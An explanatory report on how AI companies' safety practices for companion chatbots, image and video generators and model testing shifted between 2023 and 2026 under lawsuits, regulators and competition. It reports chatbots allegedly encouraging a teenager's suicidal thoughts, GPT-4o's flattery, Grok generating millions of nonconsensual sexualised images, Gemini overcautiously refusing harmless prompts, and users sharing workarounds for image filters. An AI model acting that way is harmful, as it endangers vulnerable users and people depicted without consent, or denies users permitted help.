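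Within days, users around the world found that their companions refused erotic role-play. Many were distressed, and in March Luka restored the feature, but only for people who had signed up before February. Luka said it had planned the restriction before the Italian order, so the order may not have caused it.

In 2025 the Garante fined Replika's developer, Luka, €5 million, partly because the age checks it had introduced since the 2023 order were still inadequate. That order had no noticeable effect on other companies. Character.AI launched its mobile app three months after the order and checked age only by asking users to type a birth date. xAI's Ani launched more than two years after the order and required no proof of age. OpenAI added an age gate in Italy in spring 2023, but only after receiving an order of its own.

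### The Setzer and Raine lawsuits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google that October. Her complaint, which quotes from his conversations, alleges that a character drew him into an emotionally dependent and sexual relationship and encouraged his suicidal thoughts. Other families brought similar cases.

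In May 2025 a federal judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The ruling showed other companies that such a case could reach a jury, but it did not decide whether the chatbot caused the death. Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle Garcia's case and four others, so no court will rule on causation in those cases.

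Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, discussed methods of suicide with him and discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. They also make claims about how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o before releasing it. OpenAI denied responsibility in its November reply, arguing that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times.

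On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a post about users in distress that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and could become less reliable in long ones. Microsoft had met a related problem with Bing Chat in February 2023 and responded by limiting the length of conversations. A limit like that would hurt a company much more if its users wanted a companion.

### The FTC's demands and California's law

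On 11 September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded information from seven companies: Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Instagram belongs to Meta, so the demands covered six businesses. Snap was included even though it had already been through a British investigation of My AI.

The FTC asked how each company earns money from users' engagement, approves characters, tests for harm before and after release, and enforces its age limits. It used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The demands required every large competitor to describe its precautions to the same authority at the same time, though they carried no immediate threat of a penalty.

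California's governor signed SB 243, a law on companion chatbots, on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A company must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. If it knows a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must take reasonable steps to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or encouraging them to engage in sexual acts. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

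The law did not require companies to exclude teenagers. On the same day, the governor vetoed a stricter bill that would have kept children away from many companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms. The enacted law's duties towards minors depend on what a company knows, so a firm that learns less about its users' ages may owe them less. This weakness makes companies' own age checks more important.

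### Age prediction and the end of open chat for teenagers

OpenAI announced parental controls a week after the Raine lawsuit and released them on 29 September 2025. Once a parent and a teenager link their accounts, the parent can set quiet hours, turn off features such as memory, and receive an alert if OpenAI's systems and reviewers detect signs of serious distress. The controls do not protect a teenager who does not link an account or who opens a second one.

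OpenAI announced age prediction for ChatGPT in September 2025 and began using it widely in January 2026. A model estimates whether a user is under 18 from their stated age, the age of their account, the times of day they are active and their patterns of use. Users it judges to be under 18 get a version with stricter limits on sexual, romantic and violent material. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie or an identity document.

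To use invented numbers, suppose a service has 100 million users, including 10 million minors, and its model flags 90% of the minors but also 5% of the adults. The service would restrict nine million minors and 4.5 million adults, and one million minors would still get the adult version. Lowering the threshold for flagging someone would protect more minors, but more adults would have to submit a selfie or accept a limited product.

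Adult mode would make errors in age prediction more serious, because minors mistaken for adults would get access to erotica as well as ordinary adult conversation. In December 2025 Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's consumer products, moved the expected launch to the first quarter of 2026 and said the company wanted to improve its age prediction first. OpenAI missed that date too. In September 2026 Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that after repeated delays there was no launch date, and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI had promised under competitive pressure to loosen its restrictions, but had not done so. The delays are consistent with caution about age checks, though OpenAI may also have prioritized more profitable work.

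Character.AI set stricter limits for teenagers. It had introduced a separate, more restrictive model for minors in December 2024 and weekly activity reports for parents in March 2025. On 29 October 2025 it announced that users under 18 would lose open-ended chat by 25 November and would be limited to two hours a day until then. They could still make stories and videos with characters. To identify these users, the company combined its own model for estimating age with checks by an outside firm. Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, quotes the company's description of these steps as "more conservative than our peers".

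Two weeks after the Reuters report, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid self-harm and romance in conversations with teenagers, and would limit teenagers to selected characters. In October it previewed controls that would let parents switch off one-to-one chats with characters. On 23 January 2026 it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to characters worldwide until a new version was ready. The suspension covered users who had given a teenager's birth date and those whom Meta's age prediction identified as teenagers. They kept access to Meta's general assistant.

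### Did the firms copy each other's protections?

By January 2026, Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI all estimated users' ages and gave teenagers a more limited product, so the minimum protection for minors had clearly risen. The firms may have copied each other, or each may have responded to the same legal danger. If copying was the main cause, a firm should have acted soon after a rival introduced a protection, whether or not it was under pressure itself. If legal danger was the main cause, each firm should have acted soon after it came under pressure.

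| Pressure | Company's response | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Garcia sues Character.AI, October 2024 | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention pop-ups and changes for minors | About a day |
| Reuters publishes Meta's guidelines, 14 August 2025 | Meta restricts what its chatbots discuss with teenagers | 15 days |
| The Raines sue OpenAI, 26 August 2025 | OpenAI announces parental controls | 7 days |
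| The FTC sends its demands, 11 September 2025 | OpenAI announces age prediction | 5 days |
| The FTC sends its demands, 11 September 2025 | Character.AI announces the end of open chat for minors | 48 days |
| A child-safety trial approaches in New Mexico, January 2026 | Meta suspends teenagers' access to characters | Days before the trial |

The dates fit legal and public pressure much better. A competitor's scandal was evidently not enough to make other companies careful. The clearest evidence comes from the period of about ten months between Garcia's lawsuit and the Raines', when OpenAI and Meta could see Character.AI's legal trouble and the protections it had added, yet neither introduced comparable ones for teenagers. Meta's change in April 2025 followed press coverage of its own product, and xAI launched Ani during the same ten months.

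Some companies responded too quickly to have designed their measures from scratch. Character.AI, for instance, announced its restriction a day after two senators proposed banning AI companions for minors. Pressure may have determined when companies announced measures they were already developing. But Character.AI cited questions from regulators and recent news reports among its reasons for the restriction, which supports the legal explanation.

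Copying may still have influenced the form of the protections. Character.AI offered reports to parents before OpenAI and Meta introduced their controls, and it announced the end of open chat for minors 86 days before Meta announced it would suspend teenagers' access to characters. Meta did not say it was following Character.AI, and it had a strong reason of its own to act because a trial was about to start.

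xAI is a difficult case for both explanations. It received the same FTC demand as the others but announced no comparable restriction on Ani that autumn. No bereaved family had brought a prominent lawsuit against it over a companion, which suggests that a request for information has less effect than a claim for damages. With so few companies, that is only a plausible reading.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

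Character.AI, the most cautious companion chatbot company, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, less than a year after it ended open chat for minors. Its finances suggest that something other than its caution caused the bankruptcy.

In a court application, the company attributed its lack of cash to high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) gives figures from a declaration by the company's chief executive, Colin Adams, as reported by 404 Media. The company spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024 and $10 million a month in 2025, while its revenue from all sources, including advertising, never exceeded $5.3 million a month. It switched to cheaper machines and to models that other developers had published, but still spent $56.1 million on computing in the first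 eight months of 2026. That is about $7 million a month for computing alone, more than the company's revenue in its best month. By August it was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

Legal costs worsened Character.ai's finances. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company acknowledges this in its filings but describes the business as unsustainable even without those costs. The costs arose from the harm that families and regulators alleged, not from precautions against it.

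No published figure shows how much revenue Character.AI lost by restricting minors, but a rough estimate suggests the amount was small next to the losses. About 2.1 million of its 21.6 million American accounts in March 2025, or 10%, had a declared age under 18. If those users had brought in 10% of revenue in the company's best month, they would have contributed about $0.5 million. The true figure could be several times higher, because many minors had probably claimed to be adults and teenagers may have used the service more than average, but it would still be well below $8 million.

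### The attorneys general and the sale

Character.AI's bankruptcy raised the question of whether its protections for minors would survive a change of owner. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice in the case. In the notice, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), they wrote that the restriction on minors' chats "is voluntary and could be rolled back at any time, including by a purchaser". They added that users could get around it, that it reached only users the company correctly identified as minors, and that it did not cover the stories feature.

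Several of the states had begun investigating after the Garcia lawsuit. They said they had found possible violations, including characters that posed as licensed professionals and minors' exposure to sexual and violent content, but had failed to agree on terms with the company before it went bankrupt. Only Kentucky had sued, in January 2026. These allegations may still go to court, and the filing was a notice rather than a formal objection to a sale.

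The states in effect wanted to make the company's voluntary precautions mandatory for any buyer. They wanted the buyer to check ages by more than a typed birth date, restrict minors' open-ended chats, remove characters that claim to be therapists or doctors, and keep safeguards for users in crisis. They also wanted all users to have a chance to delete their data before a sale.

The attorneys general had little success at first. Rijo (2026) found, in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, that the standard contract Character.AI filed on 5 November for buyers of the app contained none of the states' nine conditions. The lead bidder was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company set up on 13 November, one day before Character.AI selected it. According to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*, the states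 warned that the deal would not bind the bidder to Character.AI's privacy policy or to users' requests to delete their data. On 24 November the coalition, which had grown to 42 attorneys general, opposed the sale. The sale included private conversations from the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors.

Eight days later, the terms of the sale had changed. Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid that Character.AI valued at more than $32 million. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the cash part at $24.7 million. Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain legal claims. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the buyer would not receive the accounts or data of users under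 18. It did not credit the states with this change, but they had objected to the transfer of those accounts and data the week before.

The exclusion depends on the same age records that the states consider unreliable. In their October notice, the states argued that Character.AI lacked adequate age checks from 2022 to 2025 and had probably classed many minors as adults. The conversations of any minors classed as adults would pass to the buyer with the adult accounts. Smirks and Pangs has said it will maintain Character.AI's safety and privacy standards. A judge could make that promise binding at the court's hearing on the sale, scheduled for 7 and 8 December 2026.

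## Image and video generators, 2024 to 2026

Unlike companion chatbots, which mainly endanger their users, image and video generators often harm people who have never used them, such as a woman whose photograph a stranger uploads or a studio that owns a character. These people are not customers, so they cannot punish a careless firm by taking their business elsewhere. They have to complain, sue or find a regulator willing to act.

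### Google's pause in February 2024

Google kept its image generators from the public in 2022, when OpenAI was releasing DALL-E 2. On 1 February 2024 it added one to its chatbot Bard, which it renamed Gemini a week later. Within three weeks, people were sharing Gemini images that showed Nazi-era German soldiers as Black or Asian. Critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*). On 22 February Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people.

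The fault came from a safeguard. Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that Google had tuned the feature to avoid known failings of image generators, such as producing sexual images or depicting real people. Google had also tuned Gemini to show a range of people when a user asked for, say, a football player, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless prompts.

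Raghavan, a senior vice president, promised extensive testing before the feature came back. Google restored images of people on 28 August, at first only for paying users, and still refused to depict minors or to make photorealistic images of identifiable people. For six months, Gemini refused more requests than before because an earlier precaution had misfired. Google was mostly repairing that mistake, so the increase in refusals does not show that it had become more careful.

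OpenAI may have learned from the episode. When it released its next image generator a year later, it published a test for "ahistorical and unrealistic bias", which measured how often people in the pictures had the attributes a prompt implied. One example was the American founding fathers. The new generator scored 97%, against 92% for the older DALL-E 3. Willison thought Gemini's early missteps had inspired the test. OpenAI did not say so, but the test closely matches the problems Gemini had.

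### ChatGPT's image generator

OpenAI put a new image generator into ChatGPT on 25 March 2025. Earlier versions of ChatGPT had passed requests to DALL-E, a separate system. The new generator was part of the model that held the conversation, so it could follow long instructions and rework a photograph. Users uploaded pictures of their families and asked for versions in the style of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation company.

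The feature was far more popular than DALL-E 2 ever was. More than 130 million people used it in the first week and made over 700 million images, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's image generation explodes with 700M creations in first week*. Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT at one point gained a million users in an hour. *Building, launching, and scaling ChatGPT Images* (Orosz, 2025) reports 100 million new users in the first week, far more than OpenAI had prepared for.

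OpenAI loosened its rule on public figures at the same time. With its DALL-E models, it had tried to block all images of public figures. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would now depict adult public figures unless they opted out. It would still try to block sexual images, and photorealistic images of public figures who were minors. As with DALL-E 3, OpenAI refused requests for the style of a living artist. But it allowed the styles of studios, so users could still make Ghibli pictures even though the studio's co-founder, Hayao Miyazaki, was alive and had spoken out against AI-generated art.

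OpenAI gave children more protection. At launch, ChatGPT would not edit photographs of children, and OpenAI trained a classifier to recognise them. In tests, the classifier identified 97% of the photorealistic images of children, but one in five of the images it labelled as children showed something else, often a young-looking adult. OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children.

Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, defended the looser rules the week of the launch in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* (2025). She argued that broad refusals feel safest to the company but ignore everything people would have made without them. She wrote that some refusals were also insulting. The model used to refuse to make a person in a picture look heavier or more Asian, which implied that something was wrong with being either. OpenAI did not want to decide which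 public figures were important enough to deserve protection, she wrote, so it let people decide for themselves through the opt-out list. She expected some people to see the looser rules as OpenAI lowering its safety standards, and thought that was unfair to the team's research.

OpenAI's own tests show that refusals also block acceptable requests. The company could use filters to block a request or a finished image, and it could also let the chat model decline a request. On prompts from people who were trying to break the system, filters alone let through prohibited output 4.5% of the time and wrongly refused 5.9% of acceptable requests. When the chat model could refuse as well, prohibited output fell to 2.9%, but wrongful refusals rose to 14.4%. These figures support Jang's general point, but they are weak evidence about public figures, because OpenAI did not publish how many requests under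 the old rule had been harmless. An opt-out also protects only people who know that it exists.

Competition is another possible reason. Since August 2024, xAI's chatbot Grok had readily generated images of politicians and celebrities. The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT* suggested that less restrictive competitors such as xAI might have pushed OpenAI to loosen its own rules. The timing fits, but Jang's essay gives reasons that would apply even without competitors, and nobody has published an internal document like the slides from Google's "code red".

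### The next generators from xAI, Google and Meta

xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes images and short videos, in early August 2025, about 130 days after ChatGPT's generator. Google followed with Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, nicknamed Nano Banana, on 26 August, and Meta with Vibes on 25 September. The lag overstates how far Google was behind, since it had opened an experimental version of the same kind of editing to developers two weeks before OpenAI's launch.

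| | Grok Imagine (xAI) | Nano Banana (Google) | Vibes (Meta) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | Allowed, including celebrities | Users could edit photographs of real people | Public figures allowed |
| Nudity | Partial nudity in a "spicy" mode; pornographic likenesses of real people banned on paper | Banned | Banned |
| Copyrighted characters | Infringement banned on paper, with few blocks in practice | Infringement banned on paper; Disney complained in December 2025 | Infringement banned on paper; Disney also sent Meta a complaint |
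| Watermarks | Small visible logo | Visible mark and a hidden one | Visible and hidden marks |

All of them let users depict real people, so OpenAI's old block on public figures was no longer normal among large companies. A Meta spokesman told Reuters that August that Meta, like others, permitted images of public figures, though its rules were meant to prohibit sexually suggestive ones. His comparison is a small piece of direct evidence that Meta judged its own rule by its competitors' rules.

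xAI was the only company in the table to offer a "spicy" mode, which could produce nudity. Within days of the release, a reporter for The Verge chose this mode for a picture of Taylor Swift and got a topless video without having asked for nudity. xAI's written policy prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but xAI did not enforce it in the product.

### Vibes and Sora in autumn 2025

Vibes was a feed of short AI-generated videos inside Meta's AI app. On 30 September, five days after Vibes launched, OpenAI released Sora 2, a model that generates video with sound, and a social app called Sora. Five days is too short to build such an app, so neither company can have copied the other's finished product, but each may have hurried because it expected the other to release something similar.

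Both attracted users quickly. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that daily users of Meta's AI app rose from about 775,000 to 2.7 million in the four weeks around the launch of Vibes. Sora required an invitation and was at first available only on iPhones in the United States and Canada. It still had 100,000 downloads on its first day, according to Appfigures data in Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs*, and reportedly reached a million faster than ChatGPT had.

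OpenAI's consent rules for Sora initially depended on who was affected. Living people had to opt in by recording a short video of themselves and choosing who could use their likeness. Owners of copyrighted characters had to opt out if they didn't want them used, and studios learned of this only days before the launch. OpenAI required no permission to depict dead people.

| | Rule at launch, 30 September 2025 | Rule announced by 20 October |
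|---|---|---|
| Living people | Opt-in | Opt-in, with stronger blocks on unauthorised faces and voices |
| Copyrighted characters | Opt-out | Closer to opt-in |
| Dead public figures | No permission needed | Estates can opt out |

OpenAI's opt-out rule for characters lasted three days. Videos of SpongeBob and Pikachu filled the feed, and on 3 October Sam Altman announced that owners would get finer control, similar to the opt-in rule for living people. He also said he hoped to share revenue with owners who agreed. On 6 October the Motion Picture Association (MPA), which represents the large Hollywood studios, demanded immediate action and said OpenAI was responsible for preventing infringement. An opt-in rule spares studios from having to monitor every generator and object to each one separately, and leaves that work to the company that profits from the videos.

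OpenAI took longer to restrict videos of dead people. After users made insulting videos of Martin Luther King Jr., OpenAI and his estate announced on 16 October that Sora would stop depicting him while the company improved its safeguards. Other estates could ask for the same. On 20 October OpenAI issued a joint statement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and several talent agencies. Cranston's face and voice had appeared in Sora videos although he had never opted in, so the filters had failed to enforce OpenAI's strictest rule. The company expressed regret and said it had strengthened the filters.

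OpenAI tightened its limits three times in the hit product's first three weeks, when the company had the most reason to let users do as they liked. The people who objected were well known, well organised and able to sue. Private individuals whose likenesses got past the same filters had no union or talent agency to negotiate for them.

In December, Disney opted in through a business deal, agreeing to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI, without actors' faces or voices, and to invest $1 billion in the company. Disney+ would show selected Sora videos, and fans were to start making their own in early 2026, according to the announcement quoted by VentureBeat. The day before the agreement became public, Disney had sent Google a letter accusing it of infringing Disney's copyrights on a massive scale. Other AI companies could now see that Disney was willing to license its characters for a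 price, and that using them without permission would likely lead to a legal dispute.

The arrangement ended because OpenAI closed Sora. By January 2026 the app had fallen out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the United States, and on 24 March OpenAI announced the closure. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora used a lot of computing power, and that OpenAI wanted its chips and staff for business products as Anthropic and Google competed harder. The web and app versions ended on 26 April, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* gave 24 September as the end date for the API. Field (2026) reported in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator* that OpenAI also wound down the Disney deal and dropped its plan to put video generation into ChatGPT.

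The stricter rules may have contributed to Sora's decline, since many early users had come to play with famous characters. But novelty also wears off, and the app's need for scarce chips would have been a problem under any rules. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) described the alarm the app had caused in Hollywood, but OpenAI's stated reasons concerned resources. OpenAI withdrew a risky product completely, probably more because of pressure from competitors than pressure over safety. The closure came too late for people shown in videos that others had already copied elsewhere, and civil society groups complained that it offered these people no redress.

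### Seedance 2.0 and the studios

ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, launched its video model Seedance 2.0 on 12 February 2026, 135 days after Sora 2. By then it could see that OpenAI had abandoned the opt-out rule within days and that Disney was sending legal letters. Seedance nevertheless freely generated videos of famous characters and actors. A clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt, which a filmmaker said he had made from a two-line prompt, spread around the world. The MPA accused ByteDance of using American works without permission on a massive scale in a single day.

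Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter the next day. On 16 February, four days after the launch, ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. The MPA sent its own letter later that month, and in March The Information reported that ByteDance had suspended the model's global launch because of the disputes. If that report is correct, the studios delayed ByteDance in the markets where it was trying to catch up.

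ByteDance released Seedance 2.5 on 31 July. It accepts up to 30 images, 10 video clips and 10 audio clips as references for a single video, according to ByteDance's *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026). This makes characters harder to protect, because a user who uploads pictures of one doesn't need to type its name, and a filter that checks only text will miss the request. Even so, PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* describes a study in which the model blocked attempts to use the studios' property.

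On 17 August ByteDance and the MPA signed an agreement to strengthen copyright safeguards on Seedance and Seedream, ByteDance's image generator. Business Standard's *China's ByteDance signs AI copyright pact with Hollywood trade group* (2026) reported that both sides would keep working on safeguards as the technology changed. OpenAI and ByteDance each promised changes within days of launch, but ByteDance took six months to reach the agreement.

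ByteDance had seen OpenAI get into trouble for not starting with opt-in on Sora, but it made the same mistake with Seedance. It changed course after the studios confronted it directly. Similarly, the lawsuits against Character.AI did not lead OpenAI or Meta to protect teenagers until they had trouble of their own.

### Undressing people with Grok

On 29 December 2025 xAI gave users of X, the social network it owns, a feature for altering photographs with Grok. A user could reply to someone's picture and ask Grok to remove her clothes or put her in a bikini, and Grok would post the result publicly, usually without any warning to her.

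Three groups counted the results. Computer Weekly reported that AI Forensics, a European research organisation, studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. The New York Times (2026) and the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) each estimated a total for the following days.

| Who counted | Period | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in "minimal attire" | 53% of the images examined, and 81% of these showed women |
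| The New York Times | Nine days | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| CCDH | 11 days from 29 December | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65%, or about 3 million |

CCDH sampled 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok had posted and used AI to help classify them. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that 12,995 of the sampled images were sexualised, a count CCDH scaled up to estimate the total. The newspaper's total differs mainly because it counted only images of women, covered fewer days and used a conservative definition. Both totals are large enough that the difference hardly matters for judging xAI. In a few days, Grok produced more of these images than the newspaper found in whole collections on websites that specialise in sexualised deepfakes.

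CCDH's estimate for children, about 23,000, is less precise. It rests on roughly 100 pictures in the sample, so chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction, and errors in judging ages could add to that. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes all of these images as child sexual abuse material, but CCDH counted sexualised images that appeared to show children, and not all of those meet the legal definition. CCDH also did not examine the prompts, so its figures include some pictures generated from text alone. Even with these caveats, identifiable children were clearly harmed. One user turned a schoolgirl's selfie into a picture of her in a bikini, and it was still online on 15 January, as were 29% of the sexualised images of children in the sample, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized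 images*.

### Restrictions, blocks and investigations

Musk first warned that users who made illegal images would face consequences. On 9 January 2026 X limited image editing through Grok's public replies to paying users, though people could still edit images for free in the separate Grok app. The British prime minister's office objected that this turned creating unlawful images into a premium service. On 14 January X announced technical measures to stop Grok from editing images of real people to put them in revealing clothes. IT Brief UK's *Ofcom probes X over Grok deepfake sexual imagery risk* (2026) reported that X would also stop the undressing of real people where it was illegal, which left open what Grok would do elsewhere.

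Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia did so a day later, and the Philippines followed. All three restored access by early February after xAI promised or introduced safeguards. Like Italy's order against ChatGPT in 2023, the blocks immediately cut the company off from users. But the first restriction came before the blocks, so they could not have caused it. X announced the second while many governments were pressing it to act, so it is hard to tell how much influence any one country had.

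The restrictions worked better in public than in private. In January, Reuters reporters tested Grok by submitting photographs of themselves and colleagues and asking for sexualised versions. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests just after the changes, and with 29 of 43 about two weeks later. It complied even when the prompts said the people had not consented, a finding that The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) repeated in October. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that another investigation had found explicit material on the platform.

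Regulators have been slow by comparison. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026. *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (Ofcom, 2026) shows that in October Ofcom was still gathering evidence and had not decided whether X broke the law. It had found that users who had not proved their age could still see some pornography. X fixed this immediately, and Ofcom then narrowed the case to illegal content. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

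Ofcom can examine what appears on X, but British law did not let it investigate the separate Grok service for generating illegal images, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. X's restrictions worked best on the public feed, and Reuters continued to get the images from the private service.

The European Commission opened its own case in January and had not decided it by early December. European law requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports had assessed Grok, and that one of them had rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. She also cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. She concludes that xAI removed its safeguards, or never built them, for the sake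 of speed, edginess and market value. The size of the team supports the charge of neglect, but it does not show which of those motives mattered or whether competition caused the neglect.

### How rivals responded to xAI

If firms match whichever competitor has the loosest rules, we would expect Google, Meta and OpenAI to have relaxed their rules on sexualised images of real people after xAI did. They had about five months to do so after the "spicy" mode appeared, and most of a year after the undressing feature.

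No large competitor released an undressing feature or a "spicy" mode for photographs. In January 2026 Reuters gave Google's, OpenAI's and Meta's chatbots the same or nearly the same requests it had given xAI's Grok, and all of them declined. OpenAI announced that it would allow erotica in ChatGPT three months after xAI launched its companion Ani, but has not released it.

Google's and OpenAI's filters were far from perfect. WIRED reported in December 2025, before the scandal on X, that users were trading instructions for getting Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photographs of clothed women into pictures of them in bikinis, which both companies prohibited. Such enforcement failures do harm, but they differ from a decision to copy xAI, and the companies had reason to fix them once they were reported.

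By contrast, less restrictive rules on images of public figures did become normal. xAI allowed these images in 2024, OpenAI dropped its block in March 2025, and Meta cited other companies to justify its own rule. Sora is an exception. OpenAI required living people to opt in when it moved to video, where a false likeness is more convincing.

The law probably explains part of the difference. Most democracies allow people to draw politicians, but many countries prohibit sexual images of real people without their consent. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish such images, including those made with AI. A company that copied xAI's image rules would have risked prosecution as well as embarrassment, and its lawyers could see xAI's troubles growing.

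Rivals also had less to gain from copying xAI. Grok posted about 420,000 images a day on X during the scandal, while ChatGPT's users had made about 100 million a day in the first week of its image generator. The comparison leaves out images that people made privately with Grok, but it suggests that OpenAI had little reason to fear losing customers to an undressing feature. Rivals' refusal to follow xAI is therefore weaker evidence of restraint than it would be if the feature had been as popular as ChatGPT's image generator.

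Plaintiffs in one lawsuit are using the higher baseline against xAI, alleging that it failed to adopt "industry-standard guardrails", as Vergnolle notes. If courts accept that argument, a precaution that most firms take voluntarily could become a legal duty, and a careless firm would pay more for falling below its competitors' standards.

The European Union has meanwhile set a legal minimum for safety by banning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban, which took effect on 2 December 2026, covers tools built for this purpose and general tools that a company sells without reasonable safety measures (Law Society of Ireland, *EU bodies agree ban on 'nudification' apps*, 2026). Those measures can include safe prompt design and abuse detection (Kitson, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, 2026). A separate duty to watermark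 AI-generated content was due to apply from the same day (PubAffairs Bruxelles, *AI Act*).

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new ban more than it needed to enforce its existing rules. Evidence from the ban's first days partly supports her. The Commission asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were keeping undressing apps off their platforms (Benton, 2026, *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect*). But *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) found that people in the EU could still open nine of the ten most popular undressing websites.

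## Model testing and written safety policies under release pressure, 2024 to 2026

Chatbots, companions and image generators all run on models, and a company can spend less time testing a model without users seeing any change in the product. From 2023, the leading developers published policies on how they would test frontier models, their most capable ones, for dangerous abilities. Outsiders can compare the promises in these policies with what the companies later did.

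### GPT-4o's week of tests

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The model was the first big test of OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that testers had compressed the evaluations into a single week despite complaints from employees. The newspaper's sources also said OpenAI had sent invitations to a launch party before testing began, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*.

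A member of OpenAI's preparedness team acknowledged that the launch date had compressed the testing. "This [was] just not the best way to do it," the person said, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week to meet new product launch*. OpenAI conceded that the launch had been stressful for its safety staff but said it had not cut corners.

The Raine family's lawsuit against OpenAI alleges that Sam Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to get ahead of Google's Gemini announcement. The dates are consistent with this claim, but no court has tested it. More time might not have changed the decision to release the model. Employees expected it to pass, and OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes a rule allowing release at a risk rating of "medium" or below. OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium for persuasion and low in the other categories.

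### From months to days

In April 2025 eight people who worked at OpenAI or tested its models from outside told the Financial Times that testers now got days for work that had once taken months, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025). City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasts this with the six months OpenAI allowed for testing GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

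OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company revised four days after the report, explains that new ways of training models to reason let it release improvements more often, so it wanted tests fast enough to keep up. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model the policy covers. It adds slower work, such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, if its internal Safety Advisory Group requests it.

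This explanation is partly convincing, because a six-month test is of little use for a model that its developer will replace in three months. But OpenAI decides how often to release models, and competition affects that decision. Automated tests are also better at repeating known checks than at finding problems nobody expected. Later that month, they failed to catch the flattery in OpenAI's update to GPT-4o.

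METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, wrote in April 2025 that it had tested OpenAI's o3 model in a relatively short time. It expected that more effort would have revealed stronger performance.

### Models released before their safety documents

OpenAI, Google and xAI each released at least one important model before publishing a safety document for it.

| Model | Release | Safety document | What the company or its adviser said |
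|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 13 May 2024 | 87 days later | It had not cut corners on testing |
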